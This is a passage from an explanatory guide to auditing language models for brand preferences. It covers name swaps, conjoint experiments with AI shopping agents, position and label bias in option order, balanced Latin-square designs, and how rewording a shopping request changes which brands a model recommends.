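An unknown brand is like group B, because its products could be much better or much worse than the specifications suggest. If a user asks whether a single product is worth buying, an assistant that applies a fixed standard might favour the known brand when both products have 4.5 stars and the unknown brand when both have 3. An auditor who matched every pair at 4.5 stars would report only the preference for the known brand.

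The argument applies less directly to a forced choice between two products. If both have the same expected quality and the uncertainty is symmetrical, each is equally likely to be the better one, however uncertain the model is about either. A preference for safe choices would still favour the known brand, and the strength of that preference might change with the rating. In Chu and Hou's results, which are a partial check, the known brand won 96.6% of runs when both products were good and 96.7% when both were bad. These figures show no sign of a reversal, but they are so close to 100% that they could hide a large change in strength.

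A brand name that acts as a tie-breaker also has its largest effect when the specifications are identical, so an auditor who tests only identical products will report that largest effect. Neumark's remedy for the employer studies is to vary the qualifications that affect hiring and use employers' responses to them to correct for unequal spreads. The equivalent in a brand audit is to test several ratings and prices, including pairs in which the known brand is better and pairs in which it is worse.

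### Experiments that vary everything at once

Changing one attribute at a time soon requires many prompts. Conjoint analysis, long used in market research, instead changes several attributes at random in every question and separates their effects afterwards. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) explains how such an experiment can estimate the causal effects of several attributes at once. Gillani and Baig used this design in their experiment with invented doctors.

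For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues built a mock shopping page where an AI agent sees eight products in two rows of four and buys one. They used real Amazon products in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. On every trial they randomized the positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and which products carried labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices in August 2025.

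They fitted a conditional logit model, which extends the curve above to more than two options. Each product receives a score that adds up the weights of its attributes, and its chance of being chosen is its share of the exponentiated scores. Dividing the weight of one attribute by the weight of price turns it into money. If an attribute adds β to the score and the logarithm of price has the weight β_price, which is negative, the seller can multiply the price by

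λ = exp(−β / β_price)

without losing sales. For GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.83 and β_price is −1.612, so λ is 1.67 and the seller could charge 67% more.

| What the seller gains | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |

These exchange rates show that a break-even point in stars can mislead, because a small rating advantage can be worth a sizable discount. In Chu and Hou's experiment, 0.075 stars had about the same effect as a 7.3% discount. On the mock shopping page, which involved different models and products, 0.1 stars was worth several times as much.

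The mock shop also included a test without competing brands, in which seven of the eight listings were identical and the eighth had an extra 0.1 stars. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better listing 28.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 15.1% and GPT-4o 71.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. In some failures the model treated the listings as identical, and in others it treated the difference as too small to matter. If a newer Claude model tends to stay with a known skincare brand when the alternative is rated 0.1 stars higher, this could therefore be partly because such a small difference has little effect on its choice. Repeating the skincare test with two invented names would help separate this effect from brand preference.

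Allouah and colleagues did not randomise brand names, however. Each product kept its own name, picture and description, and the statistical model combined their effects into one score per product. The experiment therefore gives good estimates of the effects of ratings and labels, but no estimate of the effect of brand. The product scores were also unstable. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, the most frequently chosen office lamp and toilet paper both changed, although the products on offer were the same.

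*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) estimates brand effects using 179 real New York hotels and 28 models, including the more recent GPT-5.4. Prices, room types and several other details changed at random between tasks, while each hotel's chain, neighbourhood and star rating stayed fixed. Five models chose almost entirely by position. Of the other 23, 11 preferred all five big chains in the study to an otherwise comparable independent hotel. After Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood, the number fell to seven.

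The largest premium was GPT-5.4's for Wyndham, which fell from 2.17 to 1.23 with the same control. If two hotels matched on everything else in the statistical model, GPT-5.4 would choose Wyndham 90% of the time at the higher figure and 77% at the lower. Controlling for one fixed feature removed a large part of the apparent brand effect, and other fixed features, such as the hotel's appearance in guest reviews that GPT-5.4 had learned from, could account for more. Each hotel kept its own name throughout, so the remaining premium is weaker evidence of a brand preference than a name swap would provide.

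Auditors also can't compare raw premiums between models, because a model that chooses consistently has larger weights on everything, including brand, than one that chooses erratically. Kireyev avoids this problem for quality by dividing the weight on quality by the weight on price. At a nightly rate of $250, one extra point on the ten-point review scale was worth $107 to GPT-5.4 and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family. The same division would express a brand premium in dollars, if the model responds to price at all. Models from the same provider were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from different providers, so an auditor has to measure each model separately.

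## Option order and position bias

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to pick it because of its identifier, such as the letter A. Five of the 28 models in Kireyev's hotel experiment chose almost entirely by a hotel's place in the list. If an auditor had always listed the same hotel first, these models would have appeared to have a strong preference for or against it. More runs in the same order wouldn't correct this, because every run would repeat the same bias.

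### Telling position bias from label bias

A forced choice often gives each option a letter, for example "A. Duracell" and "B. Energizer". An auditor who swaps the brand names but leaves the letters in place balances position bias and letter bias but can't tell them apart, because the first option is always A. To separate them, the auditor has to vary the order of the letters and the order of the brands independently, which takes four prompts for two brands. The table shows how three models with different fixed habits would answer.

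| Order and letters in the prompt | Model that always picks the first option | Model that always picks A | Model that always picks Duracell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Duracell, B. Energizer | Duracell | Duracell | Duracell |
| B. Duracell, A. Energizer | Duracell | Energizer | Duracell |
| A. Energizer, B. Duracell | Energizer | Energizer | Duracell |
| B. Energizer, A. Duracell | Energizer | Duracell | Duracell |

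An auditor who only wants to measure brand preferences can remove the option letters and ask the model to answer with a brand name. This avoids label bias but not position bias.

Researchers first documented both biases in multiple-choice tests. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews that work. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported in 2024 that reordering the answers changed models' performance by 13% to 75%. Zheng and colleagues argued the same year that the letters labelling the answers mattered more than the answers' positions. Moving the letters to different positions barely changed how unevenly the models chose, but removing them reduced a measure of that unevenness from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for the small open-weight model Falcon-7B-Instruct. Falcon's remaining 13.7 suggests that the letters caused only part of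 its unevenness. The models also favoured different letters. On a balanced set of 1,000 questions, LLaMA-30B picked A most often (34.6%), while GPT-3.5 picked C most often (32.3%).

In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested newer models that return a choice from a fixed list and its probability instead of writing text. They moved the option letters and the answers separately. The questions, about rich and poor people, came from a test of social stereotypes. The percentages below show how often a model's chosen answer changed.

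| Model | Letters exchanged, answers in place | Answers exchanged, letters in place |
|---|---|---|
| Von | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Clef-flash | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Clef | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Laya | 8.7% | 28.8% |

Exchanging only the letters affected the two Clef models nearly as much as exchanging the answers, so most of their instability was label bias. Laya changed its answer more than three times as often when the answers moved as when only the letters did, which suggests that position bias was the larger problem. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues replaced the letters with "poor", "rich" and "unknown", Laya gave the same answer throughout on only 77.8% of questions, down from 91.3%. A brand audit should therefore avoid meaningful labels such as "premium" and "budget".

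### The two-order calculation

Suppose a model picks brand A over brand B in 80% of runs when A comes first and in 40% when A comes second. With p₁ for A's share when first and p₂ for its share when second, the auditor can calculate

preference = (p₁ + p₂) / 2 − 50% = 60% − 50% = 10 points

position effect = (p₁ − p₂) / 2 = (80% − 40%) / 2 = 20 points

A's average share is 60%, which is 10 points more than a model with no brand preference would give it. Listing A first raises its share by 20 points to 80%, and listing it second lowers its share by 20 points to 40%. An auditor who used only one order would have reported either a 30-point preference for A or a 10-point preference for B.

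These figures measure the distance from an even split. The gap between the two brands is twice as large, because A's 60% is 10 points above an even split but 20 points above B's 40%. An audit report should specify which measure it uses.

The calculation is valid only if first place helps both brands equally. If it helps A more than B, half of the difference is included in the measured preference for A. Testing two orders gives only two numbers, which aren't enough to tell whether this has happened.

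The calculation also treats a rise from 50% to 60% as equal to a rise from 89% to 99%, although the second requires a much larger change in the model's scores. A log-odds scale avoids this. The log-odds of a share p is

ln( p / (1 − p) )

which is 1.39 for 80% and −0.41 for 40%. The average of the two is 0.49, and half their difference is 0.90. Converting 0.49 back into a share gives 62%, slightly more than the 60% from averaging the shares directly.

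The difference is small here but grows with the position effect. If first place were worth 3 on the log-odds scale instead of 0.90, and the preference for A stayed at 0.49, A would win 97% of runs when first and 8% when second. Its average share would be only about 52%, which would make the model look almost neutral despite the same preference for A. The average of the log-odds would still be 0.49, so this scale is better for comparing models or product categories with different position effects. It fails when a share reaches 0% or 100%, because the log-odds is then infinite.

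### Robust preferences, fragile preferences and indifference

A model that always picks the first option gives each brand a 50% share over both orders. It may have no preference and use position to break the tie, or it may have a preference that is weaker than its position bias. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, proposed distinguishing these cases by changing the temperature. They presented both orders equally often and defined three terms by the share of choices that option a receives.

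| | Share of a at temperature 0 | Share of a at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile preference for a | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifference | About 50% | 50% |

At temperature 0, answers are nearly repeatable, so the model picks either the same option in both orders or the same position in both orders. At temperature 1, a weak preference can affect how often the model picks each option.

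Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that assigns values of 5 to option a and 5.1 to option b, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the model picks a when a is first (5.2 to 5.1) and b when b is first (5.3 to 5). Each option therefore gets half of the choices, which hides the preference for b.

Now suppose sampling at temperature 1 adds a random amount, drawn uniformly from −0.4 to 0.4, to the first option's value. When a is first, it wins if the amount is above −0.1, which happens 62.5% of the time, so b wins the other 37.5%. When b is first, it wins if the amount is above −0.3, which happens 87.5% of the time. The two-order calculation gives a 12.5-point preference for b and a 25-point position effect.

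Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the stronger of two résumés for a job as an engineer, nurse, journalist or estate agent, and the better of two paint colours for a child's room. The researchers sorted the options into four levels of quality and picked nearly tied pairs within each level. They also repeated the colour task with Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often each model picked the first option at temperature 1.

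| Model and task | Best options | Second level | Third level | Worst options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

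Every model favoured the first option when both options were good and the second when both were poor. The colour results come from one pair per level for each model, so something else about those colours could have contributed. The résumé results are stronger because they cover four professions. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

If brand audits show the same pattern, an auditor can't measure position bias on one set of products and subtract it from the results for another. A correction that works for well-reviewed headphones could have the wrong sign for poorly reviewed ones, so the auditor has to show every pair in both orders.

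At temperature 0, the three main models picked the same position at least 98% of the time for every colour pair. Yin and colleagues then collected 600 answers for each pair at temperature 1 to look for hidden preferences. The models had a statistically significant preference in eight of the 12 colour pairs and five of the 12 résumé pairs. Most were small, with the favoured option winning between 54% and 57% of the time, although the largest reached 66%. The pairs were designed to be near ties, so these results don't show how often position would override a preference between two ordinary products.

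Yin and colleagues conclude that order can make a model choose an inferior option. The option is inferior only by the model's own choices across both orders, since nobody independently established which paint colour was better. That standard is relevant for an audit of preferences, but it doesn't show that a user received worse advice.

The résumés also carried invented applicants' names, and position can outweigh the effect of a name. When a man and a woman competed, GPT-4o mini chose the woman about 55% of the time but chose the applicant in its favoured position 93% of the time. Strong name preferences could still be visible when the order was balanced. In comparisons of three résumés, Claude 3 Haiku picked Christopher Taylor 62 times and Andrew Harris nine times, compared with 32 each under an even split. Yin and colleagues had chosen only names common among white Americans, to avoid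 known racial associations.

### Designs for longer lists

Reversing the order is enough to control for position bias with two options but not with three, because the middle option stays in the middle. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini always picked the middle one of three plain colours, while Llama 3 8B never picked the middle one of three slightly better colours.

The most complete solution is full permutation, which uses every possible order. A list of k brands has k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 orders, so four brands require 24 prompts and ten require 3,628,800.

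Cyclic rotation needs only k prompts. The auditor moves the first brand to the end of the list and repeats this until each brand has been in each place once. With Duracell, Energizer, Panasonic and Varta, shortened to their initials, the four orders are

D E P V, E P V D, P V D E, V D E P

Each brand appears once in each position, but Energizer comes directly after Duracell in three of the four orders. If a brand looks better or worse beside a particular rival, the auditor can't separate that effect from a preference for the brand.

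A Latin square is any grid in which each brand appears once in every row and once in every column, so a cyclic rotation is the simplest kind. A better arrangement also balances the neighbours:

D E V P, E P D V, P V E D, V D P E

In a balanced Latin square, each brand directly follows every other brand exactly once. For an even number of brands, k, the square needs k prompts. When k is odd, a pair of squares with 2k prompts can make each brand directly follow every other equally often.

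| Design | 4 brands | 5 brands | 10 brands | What the design still confounds with brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full permutation | 24 | 120 | 3,628,800 | Nothing about the order |
| Cyclic rotation | 4 | 5 | 10 | Neighbours, and which brand comes earlier |
| Latin square with balanced neighbours | 4 | 10 | 10 | Longer sequences of brands |

None of these designs separates position bias from label bias if the first option always carries the letter A. Rotating the letters through every position separates the two but multiplies the number of prompts by k, the number of options. An auditor can also draw a new random order for every run, as Gillani and Baig did with their invented doctors. This balances the brands across positions on average, but in a small sample some brands will appear near the top more often by chance.

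In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten possible answers written to reflect the values of ten cultural regions. They ordered the answers using separate 10 × 10 Latin squares for each of seven subject areas, so that every region's answer appeared about equally often in each position. On average, the models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time, about twice as often as chance, and the Eastern European answer 5.6% of the time.

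The 36,977 valid answers amount to about one per model for each dilemma, so each model saw each dilemma in only one order. This is enough for the overall result, because the effect of position averages out over thousands of dilemmas, but it doesn't show which answer a model prefers for a particular dilemma. Similarly, a brand audit that uses one order per product category can compare brands across many categories, but its result for batteries alone would mix preference with the effect of position.

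Rahman and Salam describe position bias in their experiment as negligible because Cramér's V, a measure of how far the choices depart from an even spread over the ten places, stayed below their threshold of 0.10 for every region. But 15.5% of all choices of the Eastern European answer came when it was in first place, and 6.4% when it was in eighth. Since it appeared about equally often in each place, the models picked it about 8.7% of the time when it was first and 3.6% when it was eighth, a difference that would matter to a brand. Position affected the Nordic answer least, which is consistent with position having more influence when preferences are weak.

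The GYROval benchmark shows the risk of using only one option order. Didenko and colleagues recommend rotating the options, but they used a fixed order in their main test of 20 models after a pilot found no substantial order effects. They no longer have the pilot's sample size or the size of the effects it found. Each question offered two courses of action, and a model's score was the share of its choices that reflected the value under study. The second option reflected that value in 129 of the 141 questions that Didenko and colleagues could classify automatically. A model that tended to pick the second option regardless of content would therefore get a higher score. They acknowledge the problem and plan to repeat the test in both orders.

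### Measurements from 2026

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, measured position bias by reanalysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) on product descriptions, research abstracts and film summaries. Five models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a language model, and each pair appeared in both orders. For 27 sets of answers, the records show which position the model picked.

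In those sets, order decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. An item counts as decided by order if the model picked the first description in both orders or the second description in both orders. Some of these cases could be chance, because the model usually answered only once per order, and a model choosing at random would meet the definition on half of the items. Clearer evidence comes from how often a model picked the first description, which ranged from 11% to 92% depending on the model and the texts. Chance alone would keep this rate near 50%.

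Position bias pulls the average share towards 50%. Suppose order decides 40% of the items and the model picks brand A on 80% of the rest. A's total share is then

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%

Position bias can create false differences between models if it affects some of them more than others. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own product descriptions 19.5 percentage points less often than other models picked them, which could be mistaken for a bias against its own writing. Order decided 72% of the items for Llama but only 26% for the other models. Among the items that order didn't decide, Llama picked its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than the other models picked them.

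Discarding items where the choice depended on option order is an imperfect solution, because it leaves only those with the strongest preferences. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial and including it in the statistical model. The main finding of Laurito and colleagues still holds after the reanalysis, since every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time.

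Position bias can be unstable. In the experiment's records, GPT-3.5 judged the same film summaries twice on the same day and picked the first description 11% of the time in one batch and 49% in the other. An auditor needs to run both orders in the same batch and can't rely on an earlier measurement of the model's position bias. The records date from January 2025 and cover models that are now old.

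Position bias persists in some newer models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues swapped the first two of three answers in questions about 11 kinds of stereotype. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B changed its choice on 2.5% to 6.4% of questions, depending on the category. Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice on 40% to 67% when it wrote out its reasoning first, and on 18% to 27% when it didn't. Chance explains very little of this, because repeating the test with the order unchanged altered only about 0.5% of decisions across the models they retested. Von never changed its choice, because its scores, by design, don't depend on the order of the options.

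Evidence on a current commercial model is less direct. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) compared the accuracy of probabilities stated by OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna and by Jev. When the models judged each pair of survey answers in only one order, Luna's probabilities matched human judgments less well than Jev's. The difference disappeared when Denney and DiGiuseppe averaged the probabilities over both orders, which suggests order was distorting them.

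Order can also affect free text. In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe a list of topics and varied the order of the list. This changed the structure and coherence of the descriptions, and some models rearranged the topics or left some out. Auditors should therefore also reverse the order of brands in prompts such as "Compare Duracell and Energizer". An open request for a recommendation lists no brands, so it has no order to reverse.

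### Whether averaging over both orders is enough

Yin and colleagues warn that neither randomising the order nor averaging the results fully removes position bias. Randomising only changes which option benefits, and averaging can give all options the same score when the bias is strong. Didenko and colleagues, however, conclude that permuting the options is the only workable remedy when an auditor uses an API that returns only text.

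The main alternative to permutation is calibration, which estimates how strongly a model leans towards each label in general and corrects its answers for that. It needs token probabilities, and providers supply few of them. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, Anthropic supplies none, while OpenAI supplies at most the top five for each token of GPT-6 Luna's answer and none when the model reasons first. Five are probably enough for a choice between two brands, but not for a list of ten. Didenko and colleagues report that telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias. In an experiment by Brucks and Toubia, GPT-4 picked the option in the same position up to 92% of the time, and the bias disappeared only when they combined the results of all 32 versions of the prompt.

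The two positions partly concern different problems, so they conflict less than they seem to. A shopper who asks a chatbot once gets one answer from one order, and randomising that order doesn't make the answer less arbitrary. An auditor wants an average over many answers. If being listed first helps both brands equally, the model prefers the brand with the higher average share across both orders, even though position bias shrinks that brand's lead.

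However, an average near 50% is not evidence of neutrality. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models two sentences about a social group and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second, then swapped the sentences and asked again. The table shows how often each model identified the more stereotypical sentence.

| Model | When it came first | When it came second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
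| gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 81% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 100% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning | 35% | 94% | 65% |

With reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to essentially every question, so its average of 50% doesn't show which sentences it considers stereotypical. An audit that asks "Is Duracell better than Energizer?" could have the same problem. Swapping the brands reveals it, and asking in separate runs whether Duracell is worse shows whether the model favours the word "yes" or the brand that comes first. Didenko and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model's choice changes when the options swap places. If the average is 50% but the choice changes often, position bias may be hiding a preference.

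When a model picks the option in the same position every time, the auditor needs to make its answers less certain. Yin and colleagues do this by raising the temperature, but at temperature 1 they still average over both orders. Their work is therefore evidence against averaging over orders at temperature 0, and it supports doing so at a higher temperature. The preference measured this way may not match what users experience. If an app runs the same model at a temperature near 0, its users will mostly get whichever brand is in the favoured position.

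An auditor who can't change the temperature can instead use the break-even test from the skincare experiments. The auditor lists brand A first and lowers brand B's price until the model switches to B, then repeats the test with A second. Suppose the model switches at a discount of 12% when A is first and 4% when A is second. The midpoint, 8%, is the value of A's name, and half the difference, 4%, is the value of first place. This works even if the model always gives the same answer at a given price, as long as it responds to price equally in both orders.

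## Rewording the same request

A preference may depend on how the auditor phrased the question, and balancing the order of the brands does not test for this. Someone who asks for "the best CRM" (customer relationship management software) may get different brands from someone who asks for "the top CRM". To check, the auditor has to repeat the test with other wordings of the same request.

### Cosmetic and constraint-adding changes

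Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of rewording in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*. A cosmetic rewording keeps the buyer's need the same, such as changing "what are the best CRMs?" to "recommend a CRM". A constraint-adding rewording changes the need, such as by asking for a CRM for a small startup or for the best CRM in Germany.

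Only rewordings that keep a request's meaning can test whether a preference is an artefact of wording. If Salesforce loses its lead when "top" replaces "best", the lead depended on the phrasing. Mentioning a startup with ten employees changes the request itself, so a drop in Salesforce's ranking may be a sensible response to a small company's need for something cheaper and simpler.

Some rewordings are hard to classify as either cosmetic changes or different requests. For example, "top" can mean the most popular product or the best one. Jack and colleagues treat "compare top CRM tools" and "which CRM should I use" as cosmetic variants, but the first asks for an overview and the second for a decision. They treat "modern CRM" as a different request from "CRM", although few buyers want an outdated CRM.

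A good adviser could name different products in response to "best noise-cancelling headphones under $200" and "Which budget over-ear headphones have good noise reduction?", because the second request excludes earbuds and sets no exact price limit. Peec AI, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, presents them as two ways of expressing largely the same need.

People also add constraints without being asked. For *Why Everyone Prompts AI Differently (Even When They Want the Same Thing)* (2026), an employee of SparkToro, an audience research company, asked eight friends to look for a local basketball league for their children. One wanted coaches who would nurture her son's love of the game, while another gave a postcode and an age range. The best league for one family could be wrong for another, even though they shared a broad aim.

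A useful test in these cases is whether a well-informed adviser would have a reason to name different brands for the two wordings. Software that scores sentence similarity can't settle the question. Peec AI points out that "Car rental Charleston" and "Car rental Charlestown" are 95% similar by such a score, although they refer to different places. Two or three reviewers can apply the adviser test to every wording before anyone sees the model's answers. The auditor can then report the results with and without the wordings the reviewers disagreed about.

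### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Researchers first studied the effects of wording using benchmarks with right answers. Jack and colleagues review this work. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported that changes in formatting alone could shift the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. The same year, Mizrahi and colleagues used 6.5 million test instances and found that paraphrasing the instructions could change how models ranked. Both results suggested that a score from a single prompt was unreliable.

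Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this instability came from the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. On one multiple-choice science benchmark, they scored the open-weight model Gemma 2 by the probabilities it assigned to the listed options. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. When another language model judged whether Gemma's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

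However, average scores can stay stable even when individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of the answers, and on 27% of the questions the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. These changes largely cancelled out over a whole benchmark, but they would not in an audit that asks a single question about each product category.

More recent findings also differ on the size of the problem. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open-weight models and found that larger models and models with supervised fine-tuning were less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. But *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which trivial changes, such as new option labels, could make models change their answers over 70% of the time. The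 paper treats these changed answers as failures of parallel-forms reliability, the psychology term for how well two versions of the same test agree.

None of these results shows how much wording affects which brands a model recommends. When a question has one right answer, a capable model should tend to give that answer however the question is worded, but dozens of brands may be reasonable answers to a request for a CRM.

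### Reworded shopping requests

Jack and colleagues measured how wording affects recommendations. They wrote about 20 requests for business software, professional services and consumer products, with about five variants of each. They ran every variant 20 times with web search on, using GPT-5.4 mini at low and high reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort, for a total of about 6,000 runs. Two other language models classified the brands in each answer, and a brand counted as recommended only if both classified it that way.

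For comparison, Jack and colleagues ran 50 other shopping prompts 30 times each, unchanged, within a single day. Including Sonnet at high effort, this gave another 6,000 runs. They calculated the Jaccard similarity between pairs of answers. The last column of the table converts each score into the number of brands that two lists of five would share.

| Pair of answers | Jaccard similarity | Shared brands out of five |
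|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model and effort | 0.50 to 0.61 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Same prompt, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 | 2.2 |
| Constraint-adding rewording | 0.135 | 1.2 |

The 95% confidence interval for cosmetic rewordings was 0.215 to 0.361, well below the scores for repeated prompts. Jack and colleagues note that rewording a prompt changed the brands more than switching to another company's model did. The evidence for that comparison is weaker, because the score for switching models, 0.33, lies within the interval.

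The constraint-adding score (interval 0.098 to 0.175) covers changes of region, language and specificity, but not changes such as adding "modern", which Jack and colleagues place in the same category. A low score here is not a sign of a fault, because buyers in Germany and the UK may need different software.

More reasoning made little difference to how similar a model's answers were. At high effort, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.50 to 0.54 for GPT-5.4 mini and fell from 0.61 to 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With reworded prompts, similarity changed by no more than 0.05 in either direction, but this result comes from one small model, because only GPT-5.4 mini answered the reworded prompts at both effort levels.

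Jack and colleagues conclude that which brands appear depends more on the exact prompt than on the buyer's need, and that counting mentions over a fixed set of prompts is a poor way to track a brand. All four authors work for Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how businesses measure their visibility in AI answers.

One weakness of the comparison is that it used different prompts for repeating and for rewording. If the 50 repeated prompts covered markets with a few dominant companies, their answers would have been more alike for that reason alone. Jack and colleagues ran every reworded prompt 20 times, so comparing those repeats with one another would have given a better baseline.

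Changes in list length can also lower the score. Suppose "compare top CRM tools" produces ten brands and "which CRM should I use" produces three of them. The similarity is 3/10, or 0.30, although the second answer contains no new brand. The cosmetic score combines rewordings like this one with simple synonym swaps, so it doesn't measure the effect of a synonym alone.

Web search also adds variation because a new wording, like a new brand name, can retrieve different pages. Even when the prompt stayed the same, the similarity between the sets of websites retrieved was only 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and effort. The experiment used search in every condition, so it measures how the model and search engine together respond to wording and can't separate their effects.

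For a name swap, the most important limitation is that low overlap between two lists does not imply a reversed preference. Suppose "best CRM" produces Salesforce, HubSpot, Zoho, Pipedrive and Freshsales, while "top CRM" produces Salesforce, Monday, Creatio, SugarCRM and Insightly. The lists share one brand out of nine, a similarity of 0.11, but Salesforce does better than HubSpot under both wordings. An auditor testing whether the model favours Salesforce over HubSpot has to measure the difference between those two brands separately for each wording.

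### Headphone requests in people's own words

A January 2026 study seems at first to contradict Jack and colleagues. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, a company that sells AI tracking tools, asked people to write their own request for headphones as a gift for a family member who travels. Gumshoe ran the 142 requests through seven families of models and collected 994 answers. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*.

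Fishkin had expected tracking to be pointless. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), he says the brands' shares across all these requests looked almost the same as when any one request was run a hundred times. He takes this to mean that the models recognise the need behind different phrasings. In a second test, people wrote requests for an agency to design a coffee shop's brand. The leading agencies had much lower shares, which Fishkin attributes to the huge number of agencies.

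Frequent leaders and low overlap are compatible, as a short calculation shows. Suppose each answer lists five brands, and each of four leading brands has an independent 66% chance of appearing, the midpoint of the reported range. Two answers would then share on average

4 × 0.66² = 1.74

of the leading brands. If a different set of minor brands fills the remaining places each time, the similarity is about

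1.74 / (10 − 1.74) = 0.21

This is even lower than the 0.288 that Jack and colleagues found. The same four brands can therefore dominate the answers even when most pairs of lists differ greatly. The two studies also covered different markets, and there are fewer well-known headphone makers than professional services firms.

The headphone study is still weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. It covered 142 requests and seven model families, so its 994 answers work out at one per request from each family. A brand with an overall share of 66% could have appeared almost always with some wordings and rarely with others, and a single answer can't show this. People also added their own constraints, so the requests mixed cosmetic variants with ones that added constraints. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* notes that the set of brands also changed when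 the need itself changed to gaming or podcasting.

SparkToro also reported an average similarity in meaning of 0.081 between the headphone requests. Peec AI analysed 288 requests that Fishkin's followers wrote for two different needs and found that 88% to 92% of pairs with the same need scored above 0.50. The two results can't be on the same scale, so neither number is very informative without the method used to calculate it.

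Peec AI concluded that rewording has little effect until the meaning has shifted considerably. It analysed 37,804 answers from five AI search products and found that brands' average rate of mention held steady while the similarity between wordings stayed above roughly 0.50 to 0.60. For the least similar wordings, the rate fell by about half, from 4.9% to 2.5%. However, an average over many brands can stay the same while one brand gains what another loses. Peec AI also found that unbranded requests such as "best CRMs for a small remote team" were more sensitive to rewording than other types. Brand audits with open recommendations use this type of request.

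### Using the same wordings on both sides

An auditor should use every wording with both brands so that differences in wording don't bias the name swap. Suppose a model answers yes to "Would you recommend these headphones?" 90% of the time for Sony and 80% for Bose, and yes to "Are these headphones worth buying?" 60% of the time for Sony and 50% for Bose. Sony leads by 10 points under either wording. An auditor who used only the second wording for Sony and only the first for Bose would report that Bose led by 20 points.

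A forced choice puts both names in the same prompt, so they share its wording. The result can still depend on that wording, so an audit needs more than one.

The wordings in an audit are a sample of the many ways people could phrase the request. If the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about all of them, the uncertainty depends on the number of wordings as well as the number of runs. With W wordings and R runs of each, the standard error of the average preference is

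SE = √( σ² / W + s² / (W·R) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true preference between wordings and s is the standard deviation of a single run. Take σ as 15 percentage points and s as 50, which is about right for a forced choice near an even split. Four wordings with 100 runs each give a standard error of 7.9 points, while 40 wordings with 10 runs each give 3.4 for the same total of 400 runs.

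The size of a population hardly affects the precision of a random sample, which is why pollsters can survey a large country with a thousand people. An auditor therefore doesn't need to test every phrasing of a request, although Jack and colleagues doubt that a larger set of prompts would solve the problem, because buyers can use far more phrasings than any tracking company could test. The difficulty is drawing a random sample, since nobody has a complete list of the ways shoppers phrase a request. Requests from real people, such as those SparkToro collected, are probably a better source than paraphrases from a language model, which may all resemble that model's style. The auditor then has to set aside requests that add constraints.

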